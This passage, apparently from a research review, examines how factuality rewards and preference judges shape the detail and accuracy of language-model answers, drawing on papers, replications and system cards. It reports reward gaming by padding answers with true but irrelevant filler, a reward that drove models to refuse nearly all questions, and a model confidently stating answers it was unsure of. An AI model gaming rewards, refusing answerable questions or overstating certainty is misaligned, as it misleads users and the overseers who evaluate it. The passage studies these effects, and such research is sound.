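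The win rate is a poor guide to how a reader would value the improvement. The main model made half as many unsupported claims as the original and more supported ones, yet it won only 54.4% of comparisons. Chen and colleagues also compared two existing Alibaba models. GPT-4o preferred the answers of QwQ 32B, which reasons at length, to those of Qwen 2.5 32B in 68% of comparisons, although QwQ's precision was 13 points lower. QwQ gave 27.3 supported claims per answer to Qwen's 21.9, so GPT-4o may have favoured the extra detail without detecting the errors. But GPT-4o also slightly preferred DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 to the older V3, although R1 was both less accurate and less detailed, so something other than detail must also influence its choices.

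The researchers did not have people verify the gains. They used VeriScore both to train the model and to test it, with a different language model running VeriScore in each case. This guards against a model that exploits the quirks of one judge, but not against one that exploits VeriScore's method.

### Rewarding only answers without errors

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter reward in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. They gave an answer 1 point if a language model found that reference documents supported all the answer's claims, and 0 otherwise. They subtracted up to 0.2 points for bad formatting and up to 0.2 for giving little information.

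The second penalty is too small to preserve much detail. An answer that covers the question with nothing extra loses 0.2 points, and a detailed answer loses none. Going from five claims to fifteen therefore raises the expected score only if it lowers the chance of a fully correct answer by less than 20 percentage points. If each claim is 98% likely to be true, that chance falls from 90% to 74%, and the longer answer scores better. If each is 95% likely, it falls from 77% to 46%, and the shorter answer scores better.

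Wang and colleagues trained two small reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen3 4B and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B. Each test used 100 prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the answers with web search. The counts of correct claims below are the reported number of claims per answer multiplied by the reported share that were correct.

| Model and test | True before | False before | True after | False after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
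| Qwen3 4B, biographies | 4.8 | 11.8 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| MiMo 7B, biographies | 3.8 | 15.9 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, LongFact | 20.3 | 2.3 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| MiMo 7B, LongFact | 19.7 | 3.6 | 14.5 | 1.4 |

How much true detail the strict reward removed depended heavily on how reliable the model already was. On biographies, where both models had been wrong most of the time, it removed many false claims and hardly changed the number of true ones. Part of the drop in false claims came from declining to answer, which Qwen3 did for about 30% of the people and MiMo for about 20%. On LongFact, where about 85% of MiMo's claims and 90% of Qwen3's were already correct, Qwen3 lost six true claims along with 1.9 false ones. A reader who saw every error would prefer Qwen3's shorter LongFact answers only if a false claim did more than three times as much harm as a true one did good. For MiMo, the threshold is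 about 2.4 times.

MiMo's rate of wrong answers to trivia questions dropped sharply within the first 40 training steps, while its share of correct answers rose only later. The model first learned the easiest way to avoid errors, which is to say less.

The team then tried two ways to restore detail. One scored each answer by its number of claims divided by the number in the original model's answer, up to a maximum of 1. The answers got longer, but this version was the least accurate on all three long-form tests. This is unsurprising, because the score counted false claims as well as true ones. Chen and colleagues' detail term counts only supported claims, and adding a small amount of it lowered precision by one point.

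The other reward gave a point when a language-model judge, told to ignore accuracy, rated the new answer more informative than the original model's. This didn't raise the number of claims much. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge kept choosing the trained model's shorter, more accurate answers because the originals contained many hallucinations. If so, accuracy influenced the judge despite its instructions, and language-model judges don't always choose the longer answer. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

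### Asking for a level of accuracy

*Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set the share of facts that must be correct, since a student brainstorming may want a long list even if it has some mistakes, while a doctor looking up a dose won't. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning instead of a reward. The small model Mistral 7B wrote a biography, GPT-4 split it into facts, and Mistral estimated how likely each one was to be true. The researchers deleted the least certain facts until the biography reached the required accuracy, and GPT-4 joined the rest into a new text. Repeating this at ten accuracy levels gave about 3,300 training examples.

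| Share of answers that reached the requested accuracy | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no request | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Original model, request in the prompt | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Trained model, request in the prompt | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Asking the original model to be more accurate had no effect. Training helped, especially at the strictest level, but more than three-quarters of the biographies written at that level still contained an error. The trained model also met the 100% target more often than the 90% target, even though any answer that meets the first also meets the second. It evidently learned to be much more careful when asked for 100% than for 90%. Moon found a similar insensitivity when prompts stated different penalties for wrong answers.

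At equal accuracy, the trained model's biographies contained slightly more facts than the original's. Gong and colleagues counted both correct and incorrect facts, so their measure differs slightly from what other researchers call detail level. Their method also relies on the model's estimates of its own certainty, a weak point discussed in the theory section. If Mistral is confident about an invented film, deleting its least certain facts first will remove true facts before the film.

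### Repeating the experiments

These methods use different base models, tests and checkers, so their published gains can't be compared. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five methods and tested them all under the same conditions, but could not fully reproduce any of them. The five were FLAME, Huang and Chen's FactAlign, Chen and colleagues' reward (which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO), and two methods designed mainly for short questions, KnowRL and FAITH.

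Amatya and colleagues retrained FLAME at its original size of 70 billion parameters. It was again more accurate on biographies than ordinary training, but by 2.6 points of FActScore instead of the published 5.6. It won only 37.7% of comparisons with the ordinary model, compared with the 51.2% Lin and colleagues had reported, so the replication did not support the claim that FLAME improves accuracy without making answers less helpful. FLAME was already behind after the supervised stage, with a win rate of 19.3% compared with 26.1% for the model trained on human answers. It is unclear why the results differ from the original, because Amatya and colleagues ran the training once and had to substitute both the reward models, which were never released, and the judge, which OpenAI had retired.

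FactAlign treats an answer as desirable when its F1@100 is above the model's own average, and it also labels individual sentences. In an independent test on 190 LongFact prompts, answers from the version that Huang and Chen released averaged 32.4 supported and 12.0 unsupported claims, compared with 30.5 and 14.7 for the model it started from. This confirms that training with a checker can reduce unsupported claims without reducing detail. When Amatya and colleagues trained a much smaller model with the same method but left out a set of general preference data, F1@100 fell by 2.6 points. Huang and Chen also saw a loss of 0.4 points when they left that data out.

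KnowRL shows how a reward can teach a model to stop answering. It gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining, so answering earns more on average only when the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. In four of five training runs, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of questions. The fifth run, which combined a preliminary training stage with a low learning rate, avoided this. The version released by KnowRL's developers answered two of 500 short questions correctly, down from nine for the model it started from. Its score still rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, because the score counts only the questions the model answered.

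For the common test, Amatya and colleagues applied all five methods to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and scored the answers with VeriScore. The table shows results for 490 biographies. Precision is averaged over answers, so it differs from the ratio of the two counts. The last column excludes claims that a second language model identified as not addressing the question.

| Model | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Supported and relevant claims |
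|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.0 | 15.6 | 35.1% | 10.6 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 12.9 | 33.8% | 9.7 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 15.4 | 34.3% | 10.4 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 18.5 | 28.1% | 10.0 |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 15.3 | 34.2% | 9.0 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 0.2 | 37.4% | 0.4 |

No method clearly beat the original model. FAITH, which was trained on short answers to trivia questions, had the highest precision because its average biography was three words long. FLAME made 2.7 fewer unsupported claims and 1.4 fewer supported ones, so its precision stayed about the same. FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in F1@20 after the relevance filter was statistically significant, but its gain in F1@23 was not.

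These results are weak evidence against the methods. Amatya and colleagues trained each one once, on a small model, and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. They ran FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training, and predicted beforehand that it would gain far less than the published result. FLAME is supposed to train a model on its own answers to factual prompts, but here the 8B model learned from answers written by Llama 2 70B. Those answers may contain facts that the 8B model doesn't know, and according to Lin and colleagues' pilot study, training on such facts should be avoided. The results do show that the gains are fragile, and that a developer can't assume a published reward will work on another model with a smaller budget.

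### True but irrelevant claims

Amatya and colleagues call a claim filler if it is supported but doesn't address the question. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained with an early version of FactGRPO wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named three famous ones. The answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the accuracy term and 0 on the relevance term, but it still earned a high reward because the relevance term adds at most 0.1.

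Rewards like this give credit for filler, and about two-fifths of the long answers contained some, but this short training run barely changed how much filler the model wrote. In the biographies, the original model averaged 1.4 filler claims (12.0 supported minus 10.6 that were also relevant), and FactGRPO averaged 1.1. On Alpaca Fact, the figures were 4.0 and 4.4. Better evidence that training can increase filler comes from Chen and colleagues, whose model's win rate fell to 36.9% when they rewarded accuracy and detail but not relevance.

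Filler also makes it harder to tell whether raters like detail. A model trained this way may produce long, accurate answers that raters dislike for being off the point. If they then choose a shorter answer with errors, that doesn't show they tolerate errors.

### Errors in the checkers

When a checker wrongly rejects claims, answers can lose true detail. Two of the researchers in the reproduction study labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so about a third of the rejected claims did have support in the search results. The researchers balanced the sample between accepted and rejected claims, so these rates apply to each kind of verdict and not to answers as a whole.

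VeriScore rarely accepts an unsupported claim but often rejects a supported one, whereas crowd workers missed most false claims. If a checker accepts 70% of true claims and 5% of false ones, a claim that is 90% likely to be true passes only 63.5% of the time. It therefore earns the same average reward as a claim that is 63.5% likely to be true would earn with a perfect checker. Obscure true facts are the hardest to find in a search, so a model trained with such a checker will probably leave out some that it knows. Part of the loss of detail in these experiments may therefore come from the checker's mistakes, and a better checker could reduce it.

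The choice of evidence matters even more. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about twenty points for the models that wrote long answers, and FactGRPO moved from slightly below the original model to significantly above it. Two runs of VeriScore on the same answers extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time, and changing *K* shifted F1@*K* by more than 0.1. These shifts are larger than most of the differences between the methods. The relevance filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the true amount of filler is probably lower than the counts.

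### Judges who do not check

Several of these experiments found that improving accuracy reduced detail or win rate, but the two losses are different. The loss of detail depends on the model's knowledge. Wang and colleagues' models made fewer true claims on LongFact because they couldn't separate all their true claims from their false ones, and this would have happened even if human raters had never preferred longer answers. A trade-off between precision and detail therefore doesn't show what raters value.

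A fall in the win rate is more relevant to the question, because the win rate measures preference. But language models made all the win-rate judgements in these studies, without using the fact-checker or looking anything up. GPT-4 Turbo preferred Lin and colleagues' ordinary model to the accuracy-trained one. It may have detected the extra errors and still rated the answers higher, which fits the preference explanation, or it may have missed the errors, which fits the checking explanation.

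Human raters could settle this with the biographies that these two models have already written, but none of these teams ran that experiment. Researchers could show people the same pairs twice, first as they are and later with the false facts marked, which Wu and Aji's study did not do. People who still chose the ordinary model's biographies would be treating a false fact as doing less than 0.43 times as much harm, on average, as a true fact does good. People would also need to check the marks, because marking true facts as false would push raters towards the shorter biography for the wrong reason.

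## Released assistants: what developers report about length, claims and errors

The training experiments used open models, which anyone can download and retrain. The companies behind the leading assistants keep their preference data private, so most public evidence about those assistants comes from the companies' own launch announcements and system cards (reports on the tests a company ran before releasing a model).

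### ChatGPT's launch

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it called the model "often excessively verbose" and gave two causes (OpenAI, 2022). Its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and training had optimized too hard for the learned reward, a known problem called over-optimization.

OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave wrong answers that sounded plausible, and it gave different reasons for these. It said that reinforcement learning had no source of truth, and that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. It also said that the ideal answer in supervised training depends on what the model knows, but the people who write the examples rely on their own knowledge.

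OpenAI didn't link wordiness to wrong answers in its announcement, and it credited RLHF with substantially reducing untruthful output. Under the rater model, however, the two are linked: *d* is low when there is no source of truth, so the trainers' preference for fuller answers can reward false detail. The announcement doesn't help us choose between the preference explanation and the checking explanation, because OpenAI published nothing on why its trainers preferred longer answers.

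### More right answers and more wrong ones

In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. Their system card (OpenAI, 2025) compares them with the earlier o1 on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues also used, and PersonQA, which asks about publicly known facts about people. The last column below is 100% minus the two published figures, which is probably the share of questions that the model declined.

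| Test | Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models have less world knowledge. It said o1 and o3 differed because o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more accurate claims and more hallucinated ones, but that the cause needs more research.

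If the remainder does consist of declined questions, o3 answered a net 29 percentage points more of the PersonQA questions than o1, 12 of them correctly and 17 wrongly. Which model is better then depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, o3 scores 59 to o1's 47. With a penalty of one point, o1 scores 31 to o3's 26. The two are level at a penalty of about 0.7 points. On SimpleQA they are level at about 0.3 points, so a smaller penalty is enough to remove o3's advantage.

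This pattern could arise even if no one preferred detail. OpenAI trained o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning on its reasoning, and such training often uses tasks with answers that a program can check. If a wrong answer scores no lower than declining, guessing raises the average reward, as the theory section explained. But OpenAI trained o1 in the same general way, so this kind of training can't by itself explain why o3 declined less often. OpenAI may have used more of it for o3, scored answers differently or changed something else. The card's description of training doesn't cover the rewards.

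PersonQA is also a weak test of whether models pad their answers. SimpleQA asks for one fact at a time, and if PersonQA does too, a model makes "more claims" by refusing fewer questions, not by writing longer answers. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that PersonQA is internal to OpenAI and said he could find no further details about it. He found the jump from 16% to 33% interesting but wasn't sure it deserved dozens of headlines.

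The pattern has since appeared at another company. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when answering from memory. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, so it would score higher if only correct answers were counted, but its net accuracy was slightly lower. If net accuracy means the share correct minus the share wrong, the additional answers were right a little less than half the time.

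### Errors per claim and errors per answer

Longer answers need a different measure because each one contains several claims. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it published a chart titled *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers four models on requests from real ChatGPT use, with web browsing switched on. The chart shows the share of claims that were incorrect, the share of answers with at least one major incorrect claim, and the number of correct claims per answer. If *S* is the number of correct claims per answer and *e* is the share of claims that are incorrect, the number of incorrect claims per answer is *S* × *e* / (1 − *e*).

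| Model | Correct claims per answer | False claims per answer (calculated) | Share of claims that were false | Share of answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking | 7.2 | 0.3 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5, main | 5.9 | 0.6 | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 7.7 | 1.1 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.8 | 1.0 | 12.9% | 20.6% |

GPT-5's thinking version had the lowest error rate on every measure, but the order of o3 and GPT-4o depended on the measure. o3's individual claims were slightly more accurate than GPT-4o's, and its answers contained more correct claims. But its answers were also more likely to contain a major error, because they made more claims. The differences in error rates between the two models are small, and OpenAI's chart has no margins of error, so the models may be about equally accurate.

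For readers, o3 looks like a better choice than GPT-4o, since it made about 0.9 more correct claims and 0.1 more false ones per answer. Someone who could see every error would prefer GPT-4o only if a false claim did roughly eight times as much harm as a true one did good. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, preference training added more false facts than true ones to biographies, but their model answered from memory, while o3 and GPT-4o could search the web.

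The chart also shows that when models differ in ability, the one that gives more detail doesn't necessarily make more errors. The thinking version of GPT-5 gave 1.3 more correct claims per answer than the main version and about half as many false ones. As in the experiments on length, comparing models can't show what would happen if the same model wrote more.

GPT-5.5, from April 2026, repeats o3's pattern with better results. According to the newsletter writer karozieminski's account of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a single claim from GPT-5.5 was about 23% more likely to be right than one from GPT-5.4, but an answer was only 3% less likely to contain any mistake, because GPT-5.5 put more facts into each answer. The 23% probably describes a fall in errors, since a model already right about more than 81% of its claims can't become right 23% more often.

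On that reading, and if errors are fairly rare and don't cluster more than before, the chance of an error in an answer is roughly the number of claims times the error rate per claim. The number of claims GPT-5.5 made per answer therefore grew by a factor of about 0.97 / 0.77 = 1.26. Readers got about a quarter more claims and nearly the same number of false ones, so longer or denser answers offset most of the gain in accuracy.

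### What the newest system cards measure

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) still reports both the share of claims that were wrong and the share of answers with at least one error. A language model with web access checks answers to three sets of difficult prompts for factual errors. One set resembles ordinary ChatGPT requests that depend heavily on facts, one comes from conversations in which users reported a factual error, and one covers medical, legal and financial questions. On all three sets, GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the earlier default model. OpenAI warns that it chose the prompts to be hard, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

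Neither measure counts correct claims. A model could reduce both by leaving out its riskiest claims, and the figures wouldn't show how many true claims it also left out. In the same document, OpenAI reports the lengths of answers to health questions, which give a partial check. On the main health test, the average answer shrank by 21%, from 1,922 characters to 1,514. On a harder version for clinicians, it grew by 4%. If answers to the prompts about facts changed in length by similar amounts, shorter answers could account for only a small part of the 60% fall.

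OpenAI's published measures for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, are narrower. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses only conversations in which users had reported a factual error, and measures whether the new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the reported one. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when it had little time to reason.

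A measure of whole answers improves if answers contain fewer claims, even when each claim is no more reliable. Astra's advantage over Sol probably doesn't come from making fewer claims, because the two models' average answers differed in length by at most about 3% on the four health tests. But answers of the same length can contain different numbers of claims, so OpenAI would have to publish claim counts to settle the question.

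### Rankings that correct for length

OpenAI reports the lengths of health answers because the test it uses, HealthBench, can reward long ones. Graders score an answer against a list of criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI therefore ran several of its models at different levels of wordiness, measured how much the score rose with length, and subtracts that amount. The corrected score is

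corrected score = raw score − *k* × (length − 2,000) / 500

Length is in characters, and *k* is 2.99 points for the main test. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points. The table gives the results from the Astra card.

| Model | Average length | Raw score | Raw rank | Corrected score | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 1 | 57.0 | 2 (tied) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 2 | 56.5 | 4 |
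| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 3 | 58.3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 4 | 57.0 | 2 (tied) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,930 | 55.4 | 5 | 55.8 | 5 |

The correction moves Astra from third place to first. On the more difficult HealthBench Hard, it moves GPT-5.6 Sol from last to second and GPT-5.5 from third to last. On HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, the order stays the same because the models' raw scores are further apart. So the correction matters most when models are close in quality but write answers of different lengths, which is common among leading models. OpenAI designed the correction and its newest model benefits from it, but Astra also has the highest raw score on HealthBench Professional.

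Leaderboards such as Arena rank assistants by users' votes. A user compares answers from two assistants without knowing which is which and picks one. These votes are preference data, so they can favour long answers for the same reasons that trainers' choices do. Lamparth and colleagues mention controls for length in evaluations as one of the existing remedies. For votes, the natural control is an extra term in the Bradley–Terry formula:

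probability that users prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B + *g* × (length of A − length of B)))

Here *s* is each assistant's score with the effect of length removed, and *g* is the effect of length on the votes. The two can be separated because the same pair of assistants writes answers of different lengths to different prompts. Similar terms can remove the effect of headings, bold text and lists.

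Suppose assistant A beats B in 57% of votes and writes 200 tokens more on average. Without the correction, A leads by 0.28 points, or 49 Elo points. If every 100 extra tokens add 0.2 points, length accounts for 0.4 of them. A is then 0.12 points behind, or about 21 Elo points, and would win only 47% of votes at equal length. (This treats every answer as having its assistant's average length.)

The correction discounts an answer with five extra true claims as much as one with five invented claims of the same length. It therefore undervalues an assistant whose longer answers are better, and it doesn't show whether voters missed errors. A leaderboard could add terms for the numbers of true and false claims, as the section on preference records suggested for training data, but someone would have to check the facts in thousands of answers.

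### Rules for how models should behave

Developers now also write down how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec and trains Astra on examples that apply them to realistic situations. On Astra's launch page, OpenAI says it trained the model to include only the context that matters in its work, instead of repeating information that the task doesn't need.

This addresses the wordiness that OpenAI described in 2022, but it concerns whether information is relevant, not whether it is true. An instruction to leave out unneeded information would remove the filler that Amatya and colleagues found, but it wouldn't remove an invented prize from a biography, because a prize is relevant there.

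A model can follow its rules well overall without stating less when it is unsure. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, it found that the model kept particularly well to Anthropic's rules, called Claude's constitution. It also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

Better knowledge of its own uncertainty wouldn't have helped Opus 5 in these cases. In the rater model's terms, it seems to have had some information about *p* but stated the answer without hedging, as a model would after training with a low threshold. Raters who dislike hedging could have caused that, and so could tests that give no credit for declining to answer. Anthropic's finding doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

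### Why releases can't isolate the cause

This evidence is limited because, between releases, a developer may change the pretraining text, the size of the model, the preference data, the checkable tasks and the time the model spends reasoning. GPT-5.5's extra facts per answer could come from any of these changes. Singhal and colleagues measured how often the longer answer was preferred in public datasets, but outsiders can't do the same for released assistants because their preference data are private.

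Developers could publish more without releasing their data. Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who corrects a reward for one bias should train a model on the corrected reward and compare it with at least two reference models. They also recommend reporting changes in length, stated confidence and flattery as well as correctness. For hallucination, the most useful addition would be the number of correct and false claims per answer, which readers could work out from OpenAI's 2025 chart. If a company reported both numbers for one model before and after preference training, using the same prompts and search tools, readers could see how many false claims that training adds for each true one.
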